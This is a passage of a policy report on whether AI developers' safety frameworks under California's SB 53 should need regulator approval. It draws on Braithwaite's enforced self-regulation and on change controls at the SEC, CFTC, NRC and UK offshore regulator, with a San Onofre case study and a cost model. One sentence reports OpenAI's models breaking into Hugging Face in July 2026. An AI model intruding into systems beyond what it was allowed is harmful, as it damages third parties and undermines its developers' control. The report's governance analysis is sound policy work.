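Braithwaite wrote little about how a company would change its rules after ratification. He wrote that a drug company that replaced a quality test with a better method "could be permitted to immediately change its rules". The word "permitted" implies that the regulator has to agree, and the model would make little sense if a company could drop a rule the day after the regulator ratified it. But he did not set out a procedure, specify how long the regulator could take, or explain whether small edits would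 need approval.

He was clearer about changes the regulator wants. If researchers discovered that an industrial chemical caused cancer, the regulator would tell every company to write stricter rules straight away. Willing companies could follow their new rules while the regulator negotiated with the others.

### The responsive regulation pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite made enforced self-regulation part of a broader theory of how regulators should respond to companies. Under this approach, called tit-for-tat, a regulator should begin by cooperating, punish a company that takes advantage of this, and forgive it once it starts to comply. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes their version as arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement.

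They drew the available sanctions as a pyramid. The regulator uses persuasion, at the wide base, most often, and each higher level less often than the one below. In their example, the levels above persuasion are a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. A regulator that can only revoke licences may have little influence, because companies know it would never revoke one for an ordinary violation. A regulator with several sanctions can choose one that fits the offence and threaten a harsher one if the company persists.

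A second pyramid shows strategies for regulating a whole industry:

1. self-regulation, at the base
2. enforced self-regulation
3. government-written rules, with officials deciding when to punish violations
4. government-written rules with automatic punishment, at the top

A government might therefore try enforced self-regulation when voluntary rules have failed but it does not want to write detailed rules itself. Companies may accept it because they expect the next step to be worse. SB 53 falls somewhere between the first two levels, because the state enforces the companies' rules but does not ratify them.

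California's pyramid of sanctions under SB 53 stops at a capped civil penalty. The EU's system runs from informal dialogue to large fines and the withdrawal of a model, which is closer to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. If their theory is right, the EU's stronger final sanctions should make companies more cooperative during the informal dialogue.

The evidence for this part of the theory is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and a colleague found a group of agencies with enormous powers that they hardly ever used, such as the power to take over banks or stop production on oil rigs. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns". They acknowledged that the data did not show whether the benign big guns achieved their goals better than other agencies.

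Gradual escalation is also a problem when the first violation could be a catastrophe. A warning letter is of little use after a model has helped somebody release a pathogen. Ratification helps because it comes before any violation, so the regulator can object to a weak rule while it is still a draft.

### What SB 53 keeps and what it omits

| Step | Enforced self-regulation | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
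| Writing the rules | The company writes them, above a legal minimum | The developer writes them under ten headings, with no minimum commitment |
| Approving the first text | The regulator ratifies it or returns it | Nobody |
| Public comment | Before the regulator decides | Only after the developer publishes the text |
| Checking compliance | An internal group, which the regulator audits | Whatever internal governance the developer describes |
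| Managers overrule safety staff | The compliance director must tell the regulator | Some employees may report it with legal protection, but nobody has to |
| Breaking the rules | An offence | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Changing the rules | The regulator has to agree | The developer changes them and publishes any material change within 30 days |
| Responding to a new danger | The regulator can demand stricter rules | The developer decides whether to update |

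In California, as in Braithwaite's model, companies write the rules and the state punishes violations of them. These are the two features of the model that sound most radical. California left out the steps meant to ensure that the rules are worth enforcing.

Braithwaite knew of one American scheme with a similar gap. Companies that stored or transported oil had to write plans for preventing and dealing with spills, and they risked penalties of $5,000 a day for not following them. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only after a spill, but a professional engineer had to certify beforehand that the plan followed good engineering practice. SB 53 requires no such certification, and Illinois's auditors won't judge the quality of a framework either.

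Ratification would settle the dispute about a release inside SB 53's 30-day window. Suppose a developer wants to replace outside testing with internal testing and submits the new text on 1 March. If the regulator has not approved the change by 10 March, the old rule still applies, and releasing a model that day without outside testing is a violation. It doesn't matter when executives adopted or published the new text.

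This would not guarantee that the old rule survived. A regulator might approve the change because internal testing still met the legal minimum, even if the new rule protected the public less than the old one. Braithwaite's proposal let regulators demand more of companies that could comply more cheaply, so a regulator could presumably insist on more than the minimum. But he did not say that a company's existing rules should become its own minimum. Without that principle, a developer with a strict framework could ask permission to do only as much as its least careful competitor.

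The duty to report overruled advice could matter as much as ratification. Under Braithwaite's model, somebody would have to tell the regulator whenever OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group. SB 53 requires nothing similar. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. It also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

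After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a regulator with the power to demand stricter rules could have told every large developer to submit new ones for hacking tests with safeguards switched off. Instead, California investigated one company and sued it under general consumer and nuisance laws.

### Which of the claimed strengths apply to AI?

Braithwaite's main claim was that company-written rules could be more precise than general ones, which would make violations easier to prove. SB 53 shows that company-written rules aren't automatically precise, because vague promises are safer for the developer. A regulator that can return a draft could refuse phrases like "where appropriate", or at least ask the developer to say when a test is appropriate.

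Braithwaite also expected rules to change faster under his model. A government that relaxes a general rule for one company has to worry that others will demand the same treatment, whereas a regulator that changes one company's own rules does not set a precedent. This fits AI well, since the tests for dangerous capabilities change every few months. But he was comparing his model with government-written rules, and ratification would be slower than amending a framework under SB 53.

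He also argued that managers would feel more committed to rules they had written. He conceded that they would feel less committed if the regulator rejected their first draft and made them accept something they disliked. That could easily happen with a commitment to pause development.

His evidence that companies can write good rules came largely from his own research at about fifty large companies, where he found that internal rules covered more hazards than government regulations did. He promised many interviewees confidentiality and did not name them, so his findings are hard to check independently. The companies were also in established industries such as pharmaceuticals, where people had long experience of what could go wrong. The low scores that SaferAI's researchers gave AI companies' frameworks could reflect a lack of knowledge or a lack of willingness. A regulator's power to return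 a draft mainly addresses a lack of willingness.

### The costs that Braithwaite conceded

One objection is that regulators would have to read too many rule books. Braithwaite pointed to American coal mines, which already needed approval for several kinds of safety plan. Officials could usually approve a plan in a couple of working days, and about 90% of the dust-control plans were just completed questionnaires. An unusual plan could take up to 30 working days.

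The balance would be different for AI. There are only a handful of large developers, but almost every framework is unusual, so a junior official could not check one against a questionnaire. If ten developers each proposed five changes a year and each change took 30 working days to review, the work would occupy about seven full-time officials. California could afford to pay them, but it would be harder to find seven people who understand the tests as well as the developers do, because the developers would want to hire them too.

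Capture is a more serious worry, because a regulator that negotiates privately with one company may come to share its views, and fewer people keep track of one company's rules than of a national standard. Braithwaite proposed setting the most important limits nationally, as non-negotiable rules, and letting the public comment on the rest. Ayres and Braithwaite went further and wanted public interest groups to join the negotiations. Existing groups such as the Midas Project could do this for AI.

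Braithwaite admitted that there was "no satisfactory answer" to the objection that companies would write rules that are easy to evade. His reason was that a company's lawyers would always spend more time on its rules than any official could. He suspected that simple rules would still be harder to evade than complicated ones, but thought only evidence could settle the question. Companies might also try to avoid liability by writing no rules at all, so he suggested a higher penalty for having no rules than for breaking them.

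Letting companies write enforceable rules also raises a constitutional question. In 1936, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed coal producers to fix wages and working hours for their industry. Braithwaite noted that courts had been more tolerant when the government kept the final say. This may be a small point in favour of ratification, though a developer writing rules only for itself is in a different position from one writing them for its competitors.

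### Cosmetic compliance

Early readers of Braithwaite's article worried most about whether a compliance group could be independent of the company that paid it. He replied that he had seen such groups win arguments against executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety. He also suggested that the group's head, not the managers it inspects, should decide its members' pay and promotion.

Later research gave the sceptics more support. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) examined American laws that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance structure. She found little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they do not. In her view, they may largely serve to make companies look compliant.

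Braithwaite's model is less vulnerable to this criticism than the laws Krawiec studied. A company would not get a reduced penalty for having a compliance group, the regulator would audit the group, and the group's director could face prosecution for hiding a dispute with management. But the regulator would still have to distinguish a group that prevents violations from one that only produces convincing paperwork. If few employees are disciplined, that could mean either that the staff behave well or that nobody is checking for violations.

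*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, raises the same concern about AI. It warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts documents and review processes that satisfy a regulator without changing what it does. It found signs that this may already be happening, and recommends building accountability into how companies make decisions instead of demanding more reports. A duty to tell the regulator when executives overrule safety staff would do this fairly directly. The review also found that companies often put money and staff into internal governance before a rule takes effect, so even a weak law may change some behaviour.

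Reports can also become a formality for the agency that receives them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that developers' regular risk summaries to the state could turn into "bureaucratic sludge" unless officials analyse them. An agency that had to ratify frameworks would at least have a reason to read the summaries, because they would help it decide whether a proposed rule was strict enough.

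Krawiec also argued that when the law is incomplete, companies and their lawyers fill in its meaning as they apply it, and they have a large stake in the result. Ratification does not solve this problem. OpenAI did something like this with its rule on misalignment safeguards, and a regulator could have ratified the original text and still faced the same dispute a year later. But the regulator would have a record of what OpenAI said the text meant when it asked for approval. To control reinterpretation fully, the regulator would also need the power to decide what an unclear rule means.

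Nobody has tested the complete model. Braithwaite wrote in 1982 and again in 1992 that parts of it existed in industries such as aviation and mining, but that no scheme combined company-written rules with internal enforcement of the kind he proposed. Evidence that one part works or fails is therefore only indirect evidence about the whole.

### Proposals for frontier AI

No published work appears to develop a system for frontier AI under the name "enforced self-regulation", although the idea has been familiar in AI policy for some time. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) cites Braithwaite's article and his book with Ayres. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) discusses a related approach, "smart regulation", in which pressure on a company can also come from other organisations and from within the company.

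The closest argument is in *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024). They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but don't share the public's incentives, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. These assumptions are very close to Braithwaite's. But Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad legal principles and closely overseeing how developers meet them, then adding more detailed rules later. Regulators could provide that oversight by ratifying each developer's framework, though this isn't among the paper's main recommendations.

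They also assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and access to information, so they want governments to build capacity urgently. Without it, a regulator might ratify a weak framework because it could not tell that the framework was weak. That could be worse than no approval, since the developer could then tell customers and courts that the government had endorsed its rules.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve the models themselves, much as aviation regulators certify new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model had to meet before release, and the developer would design experiments to show that it met them. The developer would therefore still write part of its own test, subject to the regulator's acceptance.

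Under that system, weakening a framework would matter less. A developer that dropped its promise of outside testing would still have to prove to the regulator that its next model met the requirements on weapons risk. However, the government would have to make a decision on every covered model, whereas a regulator that ratifies frameworks has to act only when the rules change. Both regulators would need to know what counts as adequate safety, and *Certified Safe* lists writing specific requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main obstacles to its proposal.

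## How do financial, nuclear and offshore regulators control changes to company-written rules?

Regulators already control how companies change rules that the companies wrote themselves. They do so for American stock exchanges, futures exchanges and nuclear plants, and for British offshore oil and gas installations. The financial regulators mainly check whether a new rule is lawful. The nuclear and offshore regulators also check whether a change makes the site less safe. SB 53 does not require a similar check.

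| Change | What the company sends beforehand | When the change can take effect | If the regulator stays silent | What a weaker rule must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange rule, ordinary route | New text and its purpose | Normally 30 to 90 days after publication, or up to 240 if the regulator considers disapproval | The change counts as approved | Securities law |
| Stock exchange fee, interpretation or minor rule | The same | On filing, though some minor rules must then wait 30 days | The change stays in effect | Securities law |
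| Futures exchange rule | Marked-up text and a certificate that it is lawful | After 10 business days, or about 90 days more if the regulator stays it | The change takes effect | Commodities law |
| Nuclear plant design or procedure | Nothing, unless the change meets one of eight criteria | At once, or after a licence amendment | A change that needs an amendment can't go ahead | No more than a minimal increase in risk |
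| Nuclear emergency plan | Nothing, unless the plan becomes less effective | At once, or after a licence amendment | A change that needs an amendment can't go ahead | Approval of the reduction |
| UK offshore safety case | The revised text, if the change is material | After at least three months, and only once accepted | A material change can't take effect | The regulator's acceptance |

### Stock exchanges

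An American stock exchange writes rules for the brokers who trade on it, and federal law requires the exchange to follow its own rules too. To change a rule, the exchange must file the change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under the procedure in Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as part of *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*.

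The exchange files the new text with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC publishes a notice and invites comments. Within 45 days of publication, it must approve the change, disapprove it or open proceedings to decide whether to disapprove it. It can extend this deadline by another 45 days if it publishes its reasons for doing so. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension.

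The SEC must disapprove a change unless it finds that the change is consistent with securities law, so a poorly explained change should fail. But if the SEC misses its deadline, the change counts as approved. The SEC can't extend this deadline by delaying publication. Once an exchange has posted its proposal online, the SEC has 15 days to send the notice to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If it doesn't, the deadline is counted from the date of the online posting instead.

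Many changes take effect as soon as the exchange files them, including fees, administrative matters and interpretations of existing rules. Under Rule 19b-4 in the Code of Federal Regulations, an exchange can also use this route for a change that doesn't significantly affect investors or burden competition. It must give the SEC five business days' notice, and normally it can't apply the new rule for 30 days. The SEC has 60 days from filing to suspend any change that took effect this way, though a suspension doesn't undo what happened while the rule applied. If the SEC suspends a change, it must then hold proceedings on whether to approve it. In 2021, for example, the SEC suspended new market data fees at two exchanges (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Miami International Securities Exchange, LLC and MIAX Emerald, LLC*, 2021).

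The exchange chooses which review route a rule change takes. The Boston Stock Exchange, for example, proposed a new exemption from its limits on how many options contracts a participant could hold (Federal Register, 2008). It labelled the proposal "non-controversial", so the exemption took effect on filing. The exchange itself decided that loosening the limit was minor, though the exemption may have been sensible.

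Rule 19b-4 treats interpretations more strictly than anything in SB 53 does. An exchange's statement about the "meaning, administration, or enforcement of an existing rule" can count as a rule change, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), and the exchange has to file it unless the existing rule already fairly implies it. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would probably have had to file its announcement that its misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. The new interpretation would still have taken effect at once, but the regulator would have had 60 days to suspend it.

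The SEC has also penalized exchanges for changing their practices without filing anything. In 2014, the New York Stock Exchange and two affiliates agreed to pay $4.5 million to settle SEC charges that they had broken their own rules and run some services with no rule in force to govern them. The SEC didn't have to prove that investors would have been better off under a different rule.

Exchanges and similar bodies file well over a thousand proposed rule changes with the SEC each year. The SEC rarely disapproves one outright, although it doesn't appear to publish a regular disapproval rate. A low rate would be hard to interpret, because exchanges can withdraw proposals when SEC staff object.

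Refusing a change can also lead to a lawsuit. In 2022, the SEC refused to let the exchange NYSE Arca list a fund that held bitcoin. A federal appeals court overturned the refusal the next year, because the SEC had approved similar funds based on bitcoin futures and hadn't adequately explained the difference. The case counts against Braithwaite's view that a regulator can change one company's rules without setting a precedent for others. At least in the United States, a company can point to what the regulator has allowed its competitors to do.

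### Futures exchanges

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures exchanges, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. An exchange can ask the CFTC to approve a rule change, or it can self-certify the change by declaring that it is lawful. A self-certified change takes effect unless the CFTC steps in within a set time.

As of August 2026, the eCFR's *Self-certification of rules*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the CFTC ten business days. An exchange that files before business opens on a Monday can therefore use its new rule two weeks later, if there are no public holidays. It must post the submission on its website the same day. The submission has to include:

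- the new text, with every addition and deletion marked
- the date on which the exchange intends to apply it
- a certificate that the rule complies with the law
- an explanation of the rule's operation, purpose and effect
- any substantive objections from board members, committee members, exchange members or traders that the exchange didn't act on, or a statement that there were none

Under SB 53, an AI developer doesn't have to mention that its own safety staff opposed a change.

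The CFTC can stay a change, or put it on hold, if it raises novel or complex issues, is inadequately explained or may be unlawful. The agency then has 90 more days to review it, including 30 for public comment. After that, the change takes effect unless the CFTC objects that it is inconsistent with commodities law or the agency's regulations. The CFTC can't object merely because the old rule was stricter.

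If the CFTC brings proceedings against an exchange for falsely certifying a rule, it can suspend the rule during the proceedings, even if the rule is already in force. Once the CFTC has objected to a rule, its objection is presumptive evidence that the exchange can't truthfully certify the same rule again.

The regulation lists the changes that count as minor. Exchanges can correct a typographical error and report it in a weekly notice. They can change the trading floor's dress code without telling the CFTC if they keep a record. They can't treat changes to conflict-of-interest rules as routine administration. These lists leave much less room for argument than the word "material" does in SB 53.

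Two kinds of change face stricter requirements. An exchange must seek approval, rather than self-certify, for a material change to certain agricultural futures in a delivery month in which traders already hold contracts. As in the FTC's privacy cases, the concern is that people have already committed themselves under the old terms. The second kind involves clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. Under the eCFR's *Special certification procedures for submission of rules*, clearing houses whose failure could threaten the financial system must give at least 60 days' notice of changes that could materially affect their risks.

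### Changes to nuclear plants

An American nuclear plant's licence rests partly on its final safety analysis report, in which the operator describes the plant and analyses how it would cope with accidents. Operators change their plants constantly, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't want to approve every change. Section 50.59 of its regulations, reproduced in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, sets out which changes need a licence amendment.

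The operator first screens a change to see whether it affects anything the rule covers. If it does, the operator evaluates it against eight criteria. It must get an amendment before going ahead if the change would:

1. make an accident that the report already analyses more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
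4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to establish safety

It also needs an amendment for any change to the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence.

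The eighth criterion is useful because it covers how the operator measures safety as well as the plant itself. Suppose a component fails under the calculation in the safety report but passes under a more favourable one. The operator can switch to the second method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended use, though it may adjust part of the existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. Under SB 53, an AI developer needs no one's approval to replace a dangerous-capability test that its model fails with one that the model passes.

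When a change needs an amendment, the NRC publishes a notice, the public can request a hearing, and NRC staff write up their reasons for granting or refusing the amendment. Section 50.59 sets no deadline for this decision. When a change doesn't need an amendment, the operator can make it immediately, but must keep a written explanation of why no amendment was needed and send the NRC a brief summary at least once every 24 months. The agency may therefore read about a change almost two years after the operator made it, although inspectors check a sample of evaluations in the meantime.

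The rule could also, in principle, let a long series of minimal increases add up to a large one without any of them needing approval, because an operator compares each new change with the safety report as modified by earlier changes.

The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would loosen the test. An operator could use a quantitative risk model to show that a change increases the likelihood of an accident or malfunction no more than minimally. It could also adopt new evaluation methods without approval if the NRC had already approved its programme for checking that such methods are credible. The NRC would then mostly review the programme and leave individual methods to the operator.

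Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC hoped to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule, finalised in October, was the first major reactor rule completed under the executive order behind this overhaul. So the current version of section 50.59 still appears to be in force.

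### Nuclear emergency plans

Each nuclear plant also has an emergency plan, which covers tasks such as alerting the public and getting specialists to the site. Section 50.54(q) of the NRC's regulations requires a test of whether a change to this plan would reduce its effectiveness. The NRC last overhauled the related rules in *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011).

A change reduces effectiveness if it leaves the operator less able to perform an emergency planning function during a radiological emergency. The operator can change its plan without approval only if it has done an analysis showing that the change doesn't reduce effectiveness and that the new plan still meets the NRC's minimum standards. Otherwise it has to apply for a licence amendment, identifying the change, giving the reason for it and explaining why the revised plan would still meet those standards.

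For example, a plant might promise to have its full emergency team in place within 60 minutes. It could cut that to 45 minutes without approval, but it would probably need the NRC's approval to extend it to 90, even if the NRC's minimum standards would have permitted 90 minutes from the start. This gives the operator's earlier promise some protection, while still letting the NRC approve a longer time if the promise turns out to be unreasonable.

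A nuclear operator that changes its plan without the NRC's approval must report the change, with a summary of its analysis, within 30 days of putting it into effect. California's SB 53 also sets a 30-day period, but it lets companies report any change afterward, while the NRC allows this only for changes that don't weaken the plan.

The test is harder to apply when a change has mixed effects. Merging two emergency roles might leave fewer people on duty but give them clearer instructions. Anthropic argued similarly when it doubled the interval between full rounds of tests to six months, saying the old interval had led to rushed work. A regulator using this test would have had to decide whether better testing made up for less frequent testing. The July 2026 package would also give nuclear operators more flexibility to change emergency plans, according to Power Magazine.

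### Offshore safety cases

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case, a document showing that the operator has identified its installation's major accident hazards and controls their risks. An installation can't operate in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The regulator is now a partnership between the Health and Safety Executive and the government's offshore environmental regulator.

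For most installations, the rules on revisions are in the Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015. The operator must revise its safety case as often as appropriate. At least three months before making a revision that involves a material change, the operator must send the regulator a version that clearly shows the revision, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period. The revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it, even if the three months pass without an answer.

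An operator that starts working to a material revision the regulator has not accepted is still bound by the old safety case, and failing to follow the procedures in a current safety case is an offence. The operator has a defence if it can prove that following a procedure would have been worse for people's safety in the circumstances and that it had no time to revise the safety case. SB 53 has no equivalent defence, so a developer that departed from its framework to deal with an urgent danger would have to rely on the Attorney General's discretion.

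As in California, the operator first decides whether its own change is material, and the regulations don't define the word. The test in official guidance is, in effect, whether the change would alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the safety case. A new process that increases the risk of an explosion would be material, for example, but an updated telephone number would not. The operator must review its whole safety case at least every five years, and whenever the regulator directs it to. An operator that wrongly treats a series of changes as immaterial may therefore have to explain them together later.

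### San Onofre

The San Onofre nuclear plant in California shows what can happen when a company decides for itself whether it needs approval. Its operator, Southern California Edison, had to replace the steam generators in the plant's two remaining reactors. A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes. Hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through them and boils separate water outside them, making steam that drives the turbines. A leaking tube can therefore let radioactive material out of the reactor's cooling system.

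Edison ordered new generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and evaluated the replacement under section 50.59. It concluded that it needed amendments only for certain technical specifications, such as those for inspecting and repairing the tubes. The NRC therefore did not review the new design as a whole before Edison installed it. NRC inspectors looked at Edison's evaluation for the Unit 2 reactor in 2009 and found nothing wrong. Edison installed the new generators in Unit 2 in January 2010 and in Unit 3 a year later.

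On 31 January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak, and Edison shut the reactor down. The NRC staff's account, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), put the dose to a member of the public at about 0.00005 millirem, or one two-millionth of the yearly limit. The condition of the generators was much more worrying. A design error had allowed conditions inside them that made the tubes vibrate, and more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn significantly by rubbing against each other. That July, the NRC told Edison that eight tubes had failed pressure tests after less than one operating cycle.

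Edison proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for up to 150 days. In May 2013, an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for allowing a restart amounted to a licence amendment, which would have given the public a right to a hearing. In June, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently. The commissioners later vacated the board's ruling because the closure had made it moot. Power Magazine reported that the NRC cited Edison for failing to check the design adequately but imposed no fine.

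The agency's Inspector General then investigated its oversight. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) identified three problems:

- The inspectors in 2009 had missed opportunities to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation.
- The team that investigated the leak in 2012 had not recorded whether Edison had needed a licence amendment.
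- The NRC had not consistently reviewed Edison's updates to its safety report. Staff had documented reviews of only two of the six updates in a ten-year period, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*.

A careful reader could have found gaps in Edison's paperwork. The Inspector General counted at least 14 methods of evaluation that changed with the new generators but weren't mentioned in Edison's screening. NRC inspectors also found that Edison had switched computer programs without properly considering whether the NRC had approved the new one for that use. They treated this as a minor violation because they saw no reasonable likelihood that the switch would ever have required approval.

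A private blog post, *NRC OIG's San Onofre Inspection Quotes* (2014), quotes at length from the Inspector General's interviews, which help explain why nobody noticed. The inspector who reviewed the evaluation in 2009 had come to the job straight from college, and it was about his second inspection of this kind. The NRC's guidance allowed 350 hours for inspecting a steam generator replacement, but only about 60 of those were for the design, including the section 50.59 review. An NRC specialist said a good review of Edison's document would have taken far longer than inspectors had.

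Officials disagreed about whether an amendment review would have helped. A former head of the NRC's regional office called the generators "basically unlicensable". He said reviewers would certainly have asked why Edison accepted steam filling up to 95% of the volume in parts of the generator, when no other plant went above 90%. A former deputy also thought Edison had needed an amendment, but he was judging by what the NRC knew in 2013 and couldn't speak to what it knew in 2009. But a former director of the NRC's reactor office pointed out that about 53 plants had replaced their steam generators under section 50.59 without similar trouble.

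Dapas and colleagues concluded that section 50.59 was adequate. They attributed the leak to the faulty design and said the section exists to decide which changes need approval, not to verify designs. They also found that Edison's conclusion that it didn't need a broader amendment was consistent with the rule. If they are right, Edison could install a seriously flawed design without breaking the rule on approval, though it did break the separate rule on checking designs.

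Their defence of the rule also shows its weakness. Edison didn't recognise the flaw, so its evaluation left the flaw out and gave no reason to ask the NRC to review the generators. The same mistake made the generators unsafe and kept them from being reviewed by the people most likely to find it. This can happen without dishonesty. An AI developer that underestimates how dangerous its model is will probably also conclude that a weaker safeguard makes little difference.

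It's uncertain whether prior approval would have saved San Onofre. Even the former regional head accepted that an amendment review wouldn't have validated the whole design. But specialists would have checked the design against a list of criteria before Edison installed it. Instead, the NRC relied on a small sample inspection by inspectors with little time and, in one case, little experience.

Afterwards, the NRC promised better training and guidance for inspectors and began work on procedures to flag major modifications for expert review before operation. It didn't change the rule or increase the hours for section 50.59 inspections. Staff also found a potentially misleading sentence in the industry-written test guidance that the NRC had endorsed in 2000. An operator could have read the sentence as allowing it to compare a new method with the most recent version of that method, even if the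 safety report still used an earlier one. The operator could then have moved away from the approved method in small steps.

### What carries over to AI

At San Onofre, Edison had to write down why it thought it needed no amendment, so the Inspector General could still critique that reasoning years later. A developer that decides a framework change is immaterial under SB 53 doesn't have to write anything. Requiring a written explanation would add little burden and would work in any industry, as would the CFTC's requirements to mark every edit and disclose internal objections.

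Because there are few AI developers, a regulator would have perhaps ten frameworks to follow and could read every change instead of taking a sample. By comparison, the SEC deals with well over a thousand filings a year, and the NRC oversees more than 90 reactors. But with only a few frameworks, all written differently, an AI regulator would find it harder to tell an unusual safeguard from an inadequate one. The NRC can compare a plant with dozens of similar ones. The 95% figure at San Onofre would have stood out because every other plant was at 90% or below.

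Nuclear engineers can also estimate some of their risks numerically, such as how often a reactor's core would suffer serious damage and how much a new pump would change that figure. Nobody can yet calculate how much dropping an outside test raises the yearly chance of a biological attack, so "more than a minimal increase" would mean little in an AI framework. Even at the NRC, one inspector wanted the phrase to have a specific value because different people reached different conclusions. The test for emergency plans may work better for AI, because a regulator can often see, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, that a developer will test less often or give fewer people access to a report.

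In all four systems, the regulator also gives an initial approval before any changes are made. The SEC registers exchanges, the CFTC designates futures exchanges, the NRC licenses plants and the British regulator accepts safety cases. No agency approves an AI framework when a developer first writes it. A control on weakening frameworks would therefore preserve whatever level of protection each developer first chose, and would restrict the most cautious developer most.

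Companies can also respond to change controls by promising less in the controlled document. The former regional head told the Inspector General that much of the information behind a plant's licence isn't in its safety report, so section 50.59 may not cover changes to it. Companies that include more detail can end up needing approval more often. Power Magazine notes that some reactor applicants included more detail than necessary in the part of their design that is hardest to change, and then needed approval for changes with minimal safety significance. AI developers already keep parallel frameworks, and a strict approval rule would give them another reason to put their more demanding commitments in the voluntary one.

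Staffing would also be difficult for an AI regulator. The SEC delegates some of its work on rule filings to a specialist division, whose staff can compare a new proposal with many earlier ones. An AI regulator would have fewer experts and hardly any precedents. Deemed approval would therefore be risky, because a change would take effect if staff didn't review it in time. The British approach avoids this by making the operator wait, but that could also delay an improvement that the regulator wrongly suspects would weaken the rules.

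AI frameworks also change faster than most of these procedures allow. Anthropic released its five 2026 policy versions within 134 days, while the SEC can take 240 days to decide on a single contested change. The CFTC's ten business days would fit that pace better, but a framework change can allow a developer to release a model, and stopping the change later may not reverse the effects. Although an exchange can refund an unlawful fee, a developer can't retrieve model weights that others have already downloaded.

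## Should changes to AI safety frameworks need approval?

Financial, nuclear and offshore regulators can stop at least some changes to company-written rules. Whether an AI regulator needs the same power depends partly on what developers would do if it didn't have it. A simple model of developers' incentives helps to predict their behavior.

### Keeping, breaking or rewriting a promise

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until it has verified a safeguard, and the promise becomes inconvenient. The developer can:

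- keep the promise, at a cost of D, which is mostly delayed revenue
- break it, at an average cost of qF, where q is the chance that the state penalises the breach and F is the fine
- amend it openly, at a cost of r, which covers bad press, lost customers and unhappy staff

A developer that cares only about money will pick the cheapest option, so it keeps the promise only if D is less than both qF and r.

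Say the delay would cost $10 million and the chance of a penalty is 20%. The table shows what the developer would do for different fines and costs of amending.

| Fine (F) | Expected penalty (qF) | Cost of amending (r) | Cost of keeping the promise (D) | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.2 million | $2 million | $10 million | Break it |
| $20 million | $4 million | $2 million | $10 million | Amend it |
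| $100 million | $20 million | $2 million | $10 million | Amend it |
| $100 million | $20 million | $15 million | $10 million | Keep it |
| $1 million | $0.2 million | $15 million | $10 million | Break it |

When amending costs $2 million, a fine a hundred times larger stops the developer from breaking its promise, but the developer amends the promise instead of keeping it. It switches from breaking to amending once the fine passes r/q, which is $10 million here, and raising the fine further changes nothing. Making amending expensive without raising the fine also fails. In the last row, the fine stays at SB 53's maximum for one violation, and the developer does best by breaking the promise and hoping nobody notices.

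The model omits the damage to a company's reputation when a secret breach comes to light. If that damage would cost $30 million, breaking the promise costs $6.2 million on average even with a $1 million fine, and amending becomes the cheaper option again. The model also omits reinterpretation, which may cost less than any of the three options. And companies aren't purely self-interested. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in autumn 2026, although no published promise clearly required it. Most importantly, the model doesn't show whether a promise is worth keeping. If the safeguard costs $10 million and protects nobody, an amendment is the best result for everyone.

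Nobody has measured r. Anthropic still came first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index after withdrawing its commitment to pause, which suggests r may be low. But r also depends on whether people notice a change, and there is better evidence on that.

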